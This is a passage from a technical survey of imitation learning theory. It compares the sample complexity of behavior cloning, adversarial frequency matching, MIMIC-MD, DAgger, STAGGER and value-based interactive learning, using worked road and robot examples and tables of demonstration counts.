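The problem appears in a version of their environment with two roads. Each run starts on road A or road B with equal probability. Coasting at the first step sends the car to either road with equal probability, but braking on road B keeps it there. The car then stays on its road for the remaining 99 steps and earns 1 point per step on road A and no points on road B. The expert always coasts.

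Suppose that 55 of 100 demonstrations end up on road B. A learner that starts on road B and brakes 20% of the time also ends up there with probability 0.55. It matches the recordings at 99 steps and has a small mismatch at the first, so it scores better on the matching objective than the expert's own policy, but it loses about 5 points. Behavior cloning has a gap of zero here because the demonstrations contain the expert's action on both roads.

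Training both methods and keeping the better policy can still produce a bad policy. Swamy and colleagues point out that both methods do badly when a coin toss decides whether the learner faces an environment that is hard for cloning or one that is hard for matching.

### MIMIC-MD

Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert where it can and matches frequencies only where it must:

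1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves, D₁ and D₂.
2. In every state that D₁ contains at a given step, take the expert's recorded action at that step.
3. In D₂, look only at runs that have reached a state missing from D₁. Count how often such runs are in each state and take each action at each later step, including the step where they first reach a missing state.
4. Among all policies that obey step 2, choose the one whose probabilities for these runs are closest to the counts.

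The split is necessary because no run in D₁ can reach a state missing from D₁. In the two-road example, D₁ almost certainly contains both roads, so step 2 makes the learner coast and leaves nothing to match.

The learner and the expert behave identically until a run reaches a state missing from D₁, so both have the same probability P_t of reaching one by step t. The average of P_t is at most 2|S|t/(eN), by the missing-mass bound with N/2 demonstrations. Behavior cloning can lose all the reward on these runs, which is why its bound on the performance gap has a factor of H².

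MIMIC-MD loses at most the error in estimating their frequencies. Those frequencies add up to P_t instead of 1, so the argument for plain matching gives a loss at step t of at most

√(|S|·P_t/(N/2)) ≤ 2|S|√t/(√e·N).

The sum of √t over H steps is about ⅔H^(3/2), so the average gap is at most about 0.81·|S|H^(3/2)/N. The published proof by Rajaraman and colleagues has a larger constant, 16/3.

When N is small, most runs soon reach a missing state, and the bound H√(|S|/N) is smaller. MIMIC-MD satisfies both bounds up to constants. With the constants set to one, the bounds cross at N = |S|H, which is 5,000 in the recurring example. Both then equal √H, or 10 points, which happens to be the target.

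The next table compares how many demonstrations guarantee an average gap of 10 points with 50 states and 2 actions. The last two columns use the constants derived here and in the tabular section.

| Method | Rate | H = 100, constants set to one | H = 100, with constants | H = 1,000, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | &#124;S&#124;H²/N | 50,000 | 4,600 | 460,000 |
| Plain matching | H√(&#124;S&#124;/N) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
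| MIMIC-MD | &#124;S&#124;H^(3/2)/N | 5,000 | 4,100 | 128,000 |

At H = 100, the apparent tenfold advantage over behavior cloning falls to about 10% once the constants are included. The real advantage may be larger, since 4,100 is only an upper bound. At H = 1,000, the guarantee for MIMIC-MD requires little more than a quarter as many demonstrations as the one for behavior cloning, and the quiz shows that any learner without the dynamics needs at least about 440,000.

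At first it was not clear that a computer could carry out step 4 efficiently, because a run's probability is a product of the policy's choices at many steps. Rajaraman and colleagues solved this in a second paper in 2021 by treating the frequencies as the unknowns. The probability entering a state must equal the probability leaving it. With frequencies as the unknowns, this requirement is a linear equation, and the whole problem becomes a linear program. It has on the order of |S||A|H unknowns, or 10,000 in the recurring example.

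### Why a factor of √H remains

The same 2021 paper proves that the power 3/2 is the best possible for deterministic experts in general. Its main example has four states: a highway, a junction, a left road and a right road. A run starts at the junction with probability 1/N and on the highway otherwise. Each step on the highway leads to the junction with probability 1/N. From the junction the expert turns left or right and stays on that road until the end. Each step on the left road earns a reward of 1, and steps elsewhere earn nothing.

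The environment stays the same over time, but which way the expert turns at the junction may depend on the step at which it arrives. Before the first demonstration, a coin toss for each step determines the direction. The learner knows everything except the results of these tosses.

If N is much larger than H, the expert is at the junction at step t with probability close to 1/N. The probability that none of the N demonstrations is at the junction at that step is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 0.37. So for roughly 37% of the steps, the learner doesn't see which way the expert turns and can't work it out from the dynamics.

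A left turn at step t adds about (H − t)/N to the expert's average reward, and a right turn adds nothing. Each unknown turn therefore contributes a variance of (H − t)²/(4N²) to the expert's value. The tosses are independent, so the variances add up to about

0.37 · Σₜ (H − t)²/(4N²) ≈ 0.031·H³/N²,

and the standard deviation is about 0.18·H^(3/2)/N. In the quiz every wrong guess costs reward, so the losses add up in proportion to the number of steps. Here some unknown turns raise the expert's value and others lower it, so their total grows more slowly, like the distance covered by a random walk.

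This uncertainty about the expert's value limits any imitator. A learner that knows the dynamics can compute the value of its own policy under any reward function. If that value were reliably close to the expert's, it would be a reliable estimate of the expert's value, which the variance rules out. Turning left more often than the expert doesn't help either, because the learner never sees the rewards. If the environment rewarded everything except the left road, the learner would lose as much by turning left too often as it gains when the left road is the rewarded one. For N ≥ 6H, Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for every learner there is a three-state environment where the gap is at least c·H^(3/2)/N with at least a constant probability.

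This lower bound has no factor |S|. Their 2020 paper gives another lower bound, of order |S|H/N, from environments like the icy road, where knowing the dynamics doesn't help. The 2020 bound is stronger in the recurring example, because |S| = 50 is larger than √H = 10. By the earlier calculation for a road with 49 rare conditions, at least 90 demonstrations are necessary even with known dynamics. About 4,100 are enough, so the worst-case requirement is somewhere between the two.

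### When the expert is optimal

Knowing that the expert is optimal can help a great deal if the learner also knows the dynamics. Without the dynamics, it doesn't improve the worst case, because the expert in the quiz is already optimal.

This is because the gap can no longer be negative, so gaps from different datasets can't cancel in the average, and a small average gap implies that large gaps are rare. By Markov's inequality, the gap exceeds 100 times its average with probability at most 1%. It is therefore enough to match the expert's frequencies on average over datasets.

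In the four-state environment, a learner can do this by pooling the recorded visits to the junction. If 36 of 60 visits end in a left turn, the learner turns left 60% of the time at every step, including steps when no demonstration reached the junction. Its average probability of ending on the left road differs from the expert's by at most order 1/N. Rajaraman and colleagues pool over short blocks of steps instead of the whole run, and obtain a gap of order H·log(NH)/N with probability 0.99 for any reward under which the expert is optimal.

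Their algorithm MIMIC-MIXTURE extends the idea to any environment, but for a single target state at a single step. It considers only policies that copy the expert wherever they know its action. Among these it finds the policy most likely to reach the target, with probability p_max, and the one least likely to, with probability p_min. At the start of each run it follows the first policy with probability α and the second otherwise. If the expert reaches the target with probability p, the right choice is

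α = (p − p_min)/(p_max − p_min).

The learner has to estimate p, but using the recorded frequency can produce an α below 0 or above 1. Clipping α to [0, 1] introduces an average error of order √H/N. MIMIC-MIXTURE avoids clipping by estimating p, p_min and p_max from the same demonstrations, although it could compute p_min and p_max exactly. It weights the demonstrations so that the estimate of p always lies between the other two, which keeps α between 0 and 1. The average probability of reaching the target is then within order 1/N of the expert's for any horizon.

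A combination of MIMIC-MD and MIMIC-MIXTURE has a gap of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, with probability 0.99 when the environment has three states, the expert is optimal and the reward comes only at the last step. If the expert may be suboptimal, no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order √H/N with high probability.

MIMIC-MIXTURE needs a different policy for each target state, but most tasks have rewards in many states. In February 2021 Rajaraman and colleagues called it "an outstanding open question" whether one policy could match all states at once. Such a policy would have an average gap of order |S|H/N, which is linear in the horizon and matches the 2020 lower bound. This would not contradict the H^(3/2) lower bound, which applies to the size of typical errors rather than their average over datasets.

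### Adversarial imitation from a single demonstration

Practical experience with adversarial imitation looks better than any of these rates. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, trained policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to jump forward without falling. They compared behavior cloning with TV-AIL, an adversarial form of the frequency matching described above. With one demonstration, the average gaps over five experiments were:

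| Horizon | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3 | 571 | 2,543 | 6,241 |
| TV-AIL | 16 | −6 | 33 | −32 |

At 100 steps, the methods did not clearly differ. At longer horizons, behavior cloning's gap grew much faster than the horizon, while TV-AIL's stayed near zero. The bound H√(|S|/N) can't explain TV-AIL's small gap, because with fewer demonstrations than states it doesn't rule out the largest possible gap.

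Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a class of tabular environments in which each state is either good or bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 point and can lead to any good state, while every other action earns nothing and leads to a bad state. Bad states give no reward, and the agent can never leave them. The robot's fall is the model for this class, which also includes the quiz.

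In every such environment, TV-AIL has an average gap of at most order min(1, √(|S|/N)), which does not depend on H. Even with one demonstration, the policy that minimizes the mismatch takes the expert's action in every good state at every step except possibly the last, so it can lose at most about 1 point.

The smallest example has two steps, two good states (1 and 2) and one bad state. Runs start in either good state with equal probability, and the expert's action leads to either good state with equal probability. There are two demonstrations. Both start in state 1, so the learner never sees what the expert does in state 2 at the first step. One demonstration then stays in state 1 and the other moves to state 2.

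Behavior cloning picks an action at random in that state. It starts there and picks the wrong action with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This mistake loses both points, so its gap is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

For TV-AIL, let β be the probability of taking the expert's action in state 2 at the first step. The mismatch at the first step is 1 for every β, because the recordings contain no run that starts in state 2. At the second step, the learner is in each good state with probability 0.25(1 + β) and in the bad state with probability 0.5(1 − β). The demonstrations have frequencies of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the mismatch is

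2 × |0.25(1 + β) − 0.5| + 0.5(1 − β) = 1 − β.

The total, 2 − β, is smallest at β = 1, which is the expert's action, so the gap is zero. The second step supplies the information missing at the first. Behavior cloning can't use this information because it fits each step's action separately.

This result depends heavily on the structural assumption that only the expert's action avoids the bad states. A learner that knows the dynamics can then identify the expert's policy almost completely from the fact that the expert never fails, and one demonstration is enough to establish that fact. On a real robot, many slightly wrong actions don't cause a fall, so the theorem explains Hopper only by analogy.

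Xu and colleagues also show that the advantage disappears when each run stays in its starting state and only the expert's action earns reward, because a wrong action then has no effect on later states. Suppose there are two equally likely starting states and 4 of 10 demonstrations start in the first. A policy that takes the wrong action 20% of the time in the first state has a mismatch of 0.2, the same as the expert's policy. Matching can't distinguish the two policies, even though the demonstrations contain the right action. Over the whole class, the worst-case gap of TV-AIL is again of order H√(|S|/N), capped at H.

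### Linear experts and states where the action is certain

MIMIC-MD must identify the states in which it can copy the expert. When the states are continuous measurements, the learner must infer the expert's action in states that don't appear in the demonstrations, and determine when that inference is reliable.

For the car, suppose the demonstrations show the expert braking at 18 metres and coasting at 22 at some step. If the expert uses a threshold, it must also brake at 10 metres and coast at 30, but at 20 metres it could do either. An ordinary classifier would pick one action and might well be right, but a learner that simulated the expert from there could be simulating the wrong policy.

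Rajaraman and colleagues formalized this in their 2021 work on linear experts as confidence-set classification. The learner returns a classifier together with a set of inputs on which the classifier is certain to be correct, and its loss is the probability u of an input outside that set. For linear experts with two actions, the largest possible set contains exactly the inputs on which all weight vectors consistent with the data agree. MIMIC-MD then uses this set in place of the states in D₁. If the rewards are also linear in the d features, the average gap is at most of order

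H^(3/2)·√(d·u/N),

with u averaged over the steps.

A learner needs more data to be certain of the expert's action than to predict it accurately. For two actions and features spread evenly over a sphere, the smallest possible u is of order d^(3/2)/N up to logarithms, while the error rate of a good linear classifier is of order d/N. The resulting performance gap is of order d^(5/4)·H^(3/2)/N. For other distributions and more actions, the rate for u was a conjecture.

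With 5 features and H = 100, this bound requires about 750 demonstrations for a gap of 10, compared with 5,000 for behavior cloning with separate weights at each step. But if the expert uses the same weights at every step, the bound for behavior cloning requires 50 demonstrations and no knowledge of the dynamics. In this example, sharing weights therefore reduces the number of demonstrations more than having a perfect simulator does.

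Swamy and colleagues replace the strict division into certain and uncertain states with a weight between 0 and 1 for the cloned policy's estimated reliability in each state. Their method, replay estimation, runs the cloned policy many times in a simulator and multiplies the weights along each run, because a run resembles the expert's only if every action so far was reliable. It uses the simulated runs to estimate the expert's state-action frequencies for the parts of behavior judged reliable, uses held-out demonstrations for the rest, and trains the learner to match the combined frequencies.

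When the classifier's parameters are about as easy to estimate as its predictions, and few states lie close to a decision boundary, the bounds have a simple relation:

replay bound ≈ matching bound × √(cloning bound / H).

In the tabular example with 50,000 demonstrations and constants set to one, the matching bound is 3.2 points and the cloning bound is 10. The bound for replay estimation is 3.2 × √0.1, or 1 point, which agrees with |S|H^(3/2)/N. For linear experts, replay estimation has a bound of d^(5/4)·H^(3/2)/N, under weaker assumptions than the confidence-set approach needs.

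Swamy and colleagues tested replay estimation on simulated walking and hopping robots. It improved on plain matching when they added random noise to the environment, the condition in which a small sample of demonstrations gives the most misleading frequencies. To decide where to trust the cloned policy, they trained several copies from different starting points and measured the largest disagreement between them. For numerical stability, they averaged this disagreement along a run instead of multiplying weights, so the tested method differs somewhat from the one in the theorem.

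### Learning the dynamics by practice

Replay estimation works with a simulator that only produces sample runs, because the learner can estimate any probability it needs by running the simulator many times. These runs take computer time but no expert time. The main theorem of Swamy and colleagues assumes an unlimited number of simulated runs.

Learning the dynamics through practice in the real environment adds error. Suppose the learned model's distribution over next states is within total variation distance η of the true distribution for every state, action and step. A simulated run and a real one then diverge with probability at most η per step, so by the same argument as for copying errors, the model misjudges the value of any policy by at most ηH²/2. This error can enter frequency matching twice, once for the learner's policy and once for the expert's, so the gap grows by at most ηH².

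To keep this below 1 point at H = 100, η must be at most 0.0001. Estimating a distribution over 50 next states that precisely can take about |S|/(4η²) samples, which is more than a billion for each action in each state at each step. This calculation is crude because it requires the same accuracy even in states that neither the expert nor the learner would visit. Still, it shows that the learner may need a lot of practice that a bound on the number of demonstrations doesn't count. Rajaraman and colleagues asked in 2020 how much a learner can gain from a limited number of practice runs.

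A learner can also skip the model and estimate only how often its current policy visits each state-action pair, by running the policy and counting. Xu and colleagues describe this as the usual approach in robot simulations and Atari games, where the dynamics are unknown but the learner can practice. They expect their results to carry over if the estimates are accurate. The single demonstration in the Hopper experiments is therefore only the data the expert supplied, not all the experience TV-AIL needed.

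## Asking the expert for corrections during training

By practicing, a learner can see which states its actions lead to, but not what the expert would do in them. In interactive methods, the learner acts during training, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in the states the learner reaches.

These corrections reduce the factor H² in the tabular bound to H if the policy has a separate rule for each step and the expert can recover from a single mistake with little loss of reward. If the policy shares parameters across steps, behavior cloning already achieves linear dependence on H from recordings alone, so any benefit of corrections must come from elsewhere, such as needing fewer labels from the expert.

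### How DAgger works

The best-known interactive method is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations from the expert.
2. Run this policy. For every state it reaches, the expert names the action it would have taken.
3. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the policy that does best in validation.

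Suppose the first policy brakes late and gets within 3 metres of the car ahead, which the expert never does. The training data then gains the expert's answer for what to do at that distance, so the next policy can learn to brake there.

Early policies make many mistakes and reach states that later policies never visit. To waste fewer labels on such states, DAgger can let the expert choose some of the actions, with a probability that falls from round to round. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert chooses every action in the first round and none after that, often worked best.

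### From corrections to a bound

The H² reduction uses the learner's error rate in the expert's states. For DAgger, let ε be the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ μHε,

where μ is the recoverability, the most total reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards.

On an open road, coasting once when the expert would brake might lose 1 point, because the expert brakes at the next step and restores the distance. If every mistake loses 1 point, μ = 1. Coasting once when one metre behind the other car may cause a crash that loses all the remaining points, up to 100. If the learner can reach even one such state early in a run, μ rises to about 100 and the bound is again of order H²ε.

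The performance difference lemma splits the gap into H expected losses, one per step. The loss at step t comes from letting the learner instead of the expert choose that action, when the learner has chosen all earlier actions and the expert will choose all later ones. This loss is at most μ times the learner's error rate at step t, so the gap is at most μHε.

With H = 100 and μ = 1, an error rate ε of 0.1 is enough to limit the gap to 10, whereas the H² reduction requires 0.001. But an engineer can't estimate this ε from held-out demonstrations, and training changes the states it depends on.

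Ross and colleagues handle this by treating training as a repeated game. In each round the learner commits to a policy, and its loss is that policy's error rate in the states the policy reaches. A "no-regret" algorithm keeps the average loss over N rounds within γ_N of the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, where γ_N goes to zero as N grows. If the policy class contains the expert's policy, the best single policy has zero loss, so the N learned policies have an average error rate of at most γ_N, each measured in the states it reaches. A learner that picks one of them at random before each run has ε ≤ γ_N.

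Retraining on all the data so far has the no-regret property for certain well-behaved losses. But the original finite-sample guarantee required on the order of μ²H² rounds to bring the performance gap within a constant of μH times the training loss, or about 10,000 rounds in the recurring example with μ = 1. Ross and colleagues suggested that a finer analysis might make the dependence on H nearly linear.

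### What recoverability saves in the tabular setting

In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that an interactive learner in the tabular setting can achieve an average gap of order μ|S|H/N. A counting argument gives the same bound. In each of N practice runs, the learner takes the expert's action wherever an earlier run has revealed it and guesses elsewhere. The expert labels a state the first time the learner visits it at a given step, so over all N runs the learner meets at most |S| new states at each step. Its average error rate in the states it visits is therefore at most |S|/N, and multiplying by μH gives the bound.

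In the recurring example with μ = 1, 500 runs are enough for an average gap of 10, while the offline rate |S|H²/N gives 50,000 runs. The difference shrinks when both calculations allow for lucky guesses between two actions and use the sharper constants from the tabular section. They then give about 250 runs with corrections and 4,600 offline.

To show that offline learners can't match the interactive rate, Rajaraman and colleagues modify the quiz that ends with the first wrong answer so that an eliminated player can return. In each round, one action brings the player back, and the expert knows which one. An interactive learner can ask the expert for that action, but an offline learner never sees it, because the expert is never eliminated in the demonstrations. With 100 possible actions, a player who guesses in every round stays out for 100 rounds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An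 offline learner therefore still loses on the order of H points after a wrong answer, and its gap is still of order |S|H²/N.

This proof needs at least H actions, but the recurring example has only two. With two actions, a guess finds the exit half the time, so the construction doesn't show that an offline learner needs close to 50,000 demonstrations when μ = 1.

The matching lower bound for interactive learners also relies on an assumption, that N is at least |S|H, which is 5,000 here. Up to a constant, the bound is the smaller of μ and μ|S|H/N. The proof uses the original quiz, with the rewards scaled down so that a whole run is worth only μ points. With μ = 1, no policy can lose 10 points in that environment, so the bound doesn't show that reaching a gap of 10 takes 500 runs. On the road with 49 rare conditions, even interactive learners need at least 90 runs.

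### Why the saving disappears when steps share parameters

Foster and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their H/N lower bound applies to interactive learners even when μ = 1, so when the expert is deterministic and parameters are shared, no interactive method improves on log-loss behavior cloning for every policy class.

Their analysis of a log-loss version of DAgger reconciles the two results. Let Π_h be the set of rules that the policy class allows at step h. For each step, the algorithm weights each rule in Π_h in proportion to the probability that the rule assigned to all the expert's answers so far. It then follows the weighted average of the rules.

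The expert's own rule starts with a weight of 1/|Π_h| and always gives the expert's answer probability 1. The total log loss of the weighted average over N runs therefore can't exceed log|Π_h|. If the average gives the right action probability p, its chance of a mistake is 1 − p, which is at most log(1/p). So the average error rate at step h is at most log|Π_h|/N, and the step-by-step handover gives, up to constants and minor logarithmic terms,

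J(expert) − J(learner) ≲ μ · (log|Π₁| + log|Π₂| + … + log|Π_H|) / N.

If each step has its own rule, the logarithms in the bracket add up to log|Π|, so the bound is μ·log|Π|/N, compared with R·log|Π|/N for behavior cloning. If all steps share one rule, each of the H logarithms equals log|Π|, so the bound is μH·log|Π|/N. With dense rewards, this bound is better than the one for behavior cloning only if μ is below 1.

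The next table gives the number of runs needed for a gap of 10 when the class allows any action in each of the 50 states, with constants set to one.

| Policy class | Behavior cloning | DAgger, μ = 1 | DAgger, μ = 10 | DAgger, μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule at each step | 34,700 | 350 | 3,500 | 34,700 |
| One rule for all steps | 350 | 350 | 3,500 | 34,700 |

The two rows agree for DAgger because the analysis treats each step as a separate learning problem, even when the same rule applies at every step. The large numbers in the second row come from this analysis and don't show that corrections do harm. Li and Zhang prove that a version of DAgger in which the expert labels whole runs matches the bound for behavior cloning, without any assumption about μ.

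Almost all practical systems share parameters, so the second row is the relevant one for most engineers. Yet many experiments have found that DAgger outperforms behavior cloning. Foster and colleagues point out that these studies typically did not isolate the effect of the loss function, and that several used squared or hinge loss instead of log loss. They also expect interaction to help in practice for reasons that counting runs under realizability does not capture.

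### Counting labels instead of runs

One such reason is the amount of work the expert does. In DAgger, the expert labels all 100 states of every run, although far fewer labels would give the same bound for a shared rule.

Li and Zhang's algorithm STAGGER ("state-wise DAgger") asks for one label per run, at a state drawn at random from the run. The argument with weights works as before, now with a single set of weights for the shared rule. Over N labels the total log loss is at most log|Π|, so the average error rate is at most log|Π|/N and the average gap is at most

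μH·log|Π| / N,

where N counts labels. The published version adds 2·log(1/δ) to log|Π| for a guarantee with probability 1 − δ. In the recurring example with μ = 1 and one rule for all steps, STAGGER needs about 350 labels on average, or 410 for 95% confidence. Behavior cloning needs 350 demonstrations by its general bound, which contain 35,000 labelled states.

The road with 49 rare conditions proves a difference, which a comparison of two upper bounds can't do. In that example μ = 1, and every offline learner needs at least 90 demonstrations, or 9,000 recorded states, for an average gap of 10. The condition lasts for the whole run, so each demonstration shows the same decision 100 times, while STAGGER asks the expert about it only once per run.

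STAGGER makes 350 runs of its own to collect 350 labels, but Li and Zhang don't count those runs. The advantage is even smaller if the expert has to be available for the whole of any run in which it answers a question. Foster and colleagues show that when the measure is the number of runs in which the learner asks at least one question, interaction can improve on the behavior cloning bound by at most a logarithmic factor in general.

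Answering a request may also take the expert more effort than recording an action. If it takes C times as much, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is below R/μ, which is 100 in the example. In *Understanding the utility of interaction in imitation learning*, Zhang lists modelling this effort realistically as an open problem, because demonstrating ten consecutive steps should be much easier than labelling ten unrelated frames.

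The advantage was much smaller than 100 in Li and Zhang's experiments, which compared the two methods on four simulated robots with 1,000 steps per run. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behavior cloning while using half as many labelled states. The benefit was clearer on the harder tasks than on Ant and Hopper. Li and Zhang put the tolerable cost ratio for the walking figure at about 3. These tasks have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover, and performance on them is known to depend little on the horizon.

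### Starting from recordings and then asking

A learner that starts from scratch also has a cold-start problem, because its first policies crash early and the expert labels many crashes but few of the states that a competent driver meets.

WARM-STAGGER, Li and Zhang's hybrid algorithm, starts from recorded demonstrations. It discards every policy that disagrees with any recorded action, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its performance gap is at most on the order of the smaller of two bounds, one based on the recordings and the other on the expert's labels. When policies use the same rule at every step, the first bound can be up to H times worse than the bound for plain behavior cloning, because the algorithm may draw a different remaining policy at each step. Li and Zhang conjecture that a better proof would remove this factor.

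A guarantee of this form promises only that the hybrid isn't much worse than the better of its two sources. To show that it can beat both, Li and Zhang construct an environment in which a driver travels along the edge of a cliff:

- On the edge, a wrong action sends the car over the cliff for good. The expert's action usually keeps it on the edge and occasionally leads to a safe slope.
- On the slope, the expert's action leads back to the edge, and a wrong action leads to a rest area.
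- In the rest area, a driver who doesn't know the way out stays until the end of the run. The expert never goes there.

Behavior cloning has no demonstrations from the rest area, so it has to learn the right action on nearly the whole slope to avoid getting stuck there. STAGGER falls off the cliff before it has visited much of the edge. The hybrid learns how to act at the edge from recorded demonstrations, and how to leave the rest area by asking the expert one or two questions.

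With S states, behavior cloning can still lose order H points after order S demonstrations, and STAGGER can still lose as much after order HS labels. The hybrid matches the expert with about S/H demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant number of labels.

Li and Zhang simulated a variant with 200 states on the edge, 1,000 on the slope and 100 steps per run. Behavior cloning did badly even when its data covered 80% of the slope. When the hybrid started with 800 recorded states, equivalent to eight full runs, it did much better than either pure method with the same number of labels. When it started with only 200, it first had to explore the edge, much as STAGGER does.

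This environment contains exactly the two difficulties that the hybrid solves. On the simulated robots, the hybrid performed about as well as STAGGER when both kinds of label cost the same. When an answer cost twice as much as a recorded action, the hybrid was, in Zhang's words, "sometimes" more cost-efficient than both alternatives, depending on how much of the budget went to recordings.

### Advantages that have nothing to do with the horizon

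Foster and colleagues constructed three small environments in which interaction helps for other reasons.

In the first, a run has two steps. The driver chooses among K roads, and half of them lead to a place where every action earns a point. The others lead to a junction where only one of two turns earns the point. The expert picks at random among the good roads, so it never reaches the junction. An offline learner that has to reproduce this random choice needs on the order of K demonstrations to learn which roads are good. An interactive learner can pick roads at random and ask the expert what to do at the junction. It reaches the junction within five runs with probability 97%, and once it knows the right turn, it earns the point on every road without having to learn which roads are good.

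The lower bound covers only "proper" learners, which must return a policy from the given class. In this example, each policy in the class chooses uniformly among K/2 roads. Without this restriction, a learner could match the expert's score after one demonstration by always taking the road it saw the expert take. Foster and colleagues expected that a more complicated construction would rule out strategies like this.

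The second environment concerns value feedback, in which the expert also reveals how much each action would lose. The junction now has K turns, half of which earn the point, and the expert picks among those at random. After one visit, a learner with value feedback can choose any turn that loses nothing. Proper learners that see only the expert's chosen actions need on the order of K runs. Adding values to recorded demonstrations doesn't help, because the recordings never contain the junction. This result has the same weakness as the first, since a learner could repeat the one turn the expert named.

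The third environment needs no such restriction. It extends the road that is usually dry and rarely icy, where two possible experts differ only on ice. A turn-off leads from the dry road to a practice track, where the expert handles the car exactly as it would on ice. Neither expert takes the turn-off. A learner that takes it and queries the expert once there can identify which expert it has, so its gap is zero whatever the rewards. Offline learners still have a gap of order H/N, and so does DAgger, because it only runs policies from the class, none of which takes the turn-off.

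### Learning the expert's values instead of its actions

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, July 2026) proved a lower bound for all offline learners, proper or not. The learner has a class of value functions that contains the expert's Q(s,a), the expected remaining reward after action a in state s, but no class of policies that contains the expert's policy.

A value function can be much simpler than a policy. For example, a driver might choose between two equally good lanes according to the colour of the nearest billboard. Predicting the driver's choices requires learning how billboard colour affects them, but the value function only has to give both lanes the same value.

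A two-step example shows why recorded demonstrations are not enough. At the first step, left and right are worth the same, and the expert always goes left, where every action earns a point. On the right, only one of two actions earns the point. The class contains two value functions, one for each action that might earn it, and the demonstrations never show which is correct. A learner that chooses actions by their value has no reason to prefer left, so it goes right half the time. It then picks the wrong action in half of those cases, losing 1/4 of a point on average. Viano and colleagues prove that policies derived from value functions in this way can have a gap of at least 1/4 for any number of demonstrations.

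Behavior cloning solves this example with one demonstration, by copying the left turn. But if runs can begin in X different states, each with its own arbitrary choice, copying works only in states where a demonstration has shown the choice. In such an environment, any offline algorithm needs on the order of X/ε demonstrations to reach a gap of ε, even though H is only 2 and the class contains only two value functions. With 1,000 starting states and a target gap of 0.1, it needs about 10,000 demonstrations. An interactive learner needs to ask the expert only one question, in a state that the expert never visits.

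The interactive algorithm, OVI, learns one step at a time. It runs the policy learned so far up to step h and queries the expert for an action in the states it reaches. Two programs then compete. One searches the class for the value function that most favours the expert's actions over the learner's, and the other shifts the learner towards actions with a high value under that function. The policy for earlier steps is already fixed, so the distribution of states at step h doesn't change during this game.

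The number of questions depends on the logarithm of the number of value functions, but not on the size of the policy class. The bound is of order H⁵R⁴/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 5 × 10¹³ questions for two value functions and the sizes in the recurring example. A variant reduces the order to H³R²/ε², or about 70 million questions in the same example. These bounds show that the number of questions is polynomial in H and 1/ε, but they don't indicate how many a real learner would need.

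Knowing a class that contains the reward function is not enough, even with interaction, because the learner can't tell from rewards which actions lead to the rewarding states. For tasks with at least two steps, the next table shows when the required amount of expert data can be polynomial in H, 1/ε and the logarithm of the class size.

| The learner's class contains | Offline | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
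| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The reward function | No | No |

The entries are worst cases. Viano and colleagues also show that an offline learner can succeed with value functions if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the state space well. They don't consider good coverage easy to obtain.

The experiments compared OVI with behavior cloning and DAgger on four small control tasks. The expert's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Each method had 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of corrections, and the results are averages over 50 repetitions. With 64 units per layer, behavior cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner's network shrank, while OVI performed well even with two units per layer. The tested version of OVI used the same policy at every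 step, so it only approximates the algorithm in the theorem.

In a separate synthetic environment, OVI's performance gap fell faster than DAgger's. DAgger's runs became more like the expert's during training, but OVI's stayed the same distance from the expert's.

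## When the policy class cannot represent the expert or the demonstrations are noisy

When no policy in the class matches the expert, the performance gap may never shrink to zero, however many demonstrations the learner has. Training with log loss can make the remaining error about H times that of the best policy in the class, where H is the number of steps in a demonstration. If the expert makes random mistakes and the learner has to do what the expert intended, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with H.

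### Measuring how badly a class fits

Take the road that is usually dry, with 1 run in 100 on ice. The expert is deterministic, and a single wrong action forfeits all 100 points of a run. The class contains only two policies:

- The dry-road policy copies the expert perfectly on a dry road. On ice it takes the expert's action with probability 0.1 at each step.
- The ice policy copies the expert perfectly on ice. On a dry road it takes the expert's action with probability 0.98 at each step.

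The dry-road policy fails only in icy runs, so it loses 1 point on average. The ice policy has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of completing a dry run without a mistake, and it loses 86 points on average.

The table compares three measures of misfit, including the chi-squared distance, which is new here. This distance uses the ratio of a run's probability under the expert to its probability under the policy. It equals the average of this ratio over the expert's runs, minus 1.

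| Measure of misfit | Dry-road policy | Ice policy | Multiplier in the bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 0.009 | 0.020 | R·H |
| Squared Hellinger distance between trajectories | 0.02 | 1.26 | R |
| Chi-squared distance between trajectories | about 10⁹⁸ | 6.5 | R |

Multiplying the dry-road policy's error rate per step by R·H gives a bound of 90 points on its loss, although the true loss is 1 point. The other two distances compare whole runs, so their multiplier is only R.

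Foster and colleagues proved that minimizing log loss bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy and the expert, up to a constant, by log(|Π|/δ)/N plus the smallest chi-squared distance from the expert to any policy in the class. H does not appear explicitly in this bound, but the chi-squared distance can grow exponentially with H. An icy run of 100 steps is 10¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the dry-road policy than under the expert, which makes the dry-road policy look far worse even though it is the better one. The smallest chi-squared distance in the class is 6.5, which is too large for the bound to rule out any performance gap.

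### Why log loss can multiply the misfit by H

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* therefore measures misfit by the squared Hellinger distance D² between trajectories and asks for guarantees of the form

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C · (smallest D² in the class) + an error that vanishes as N grows.

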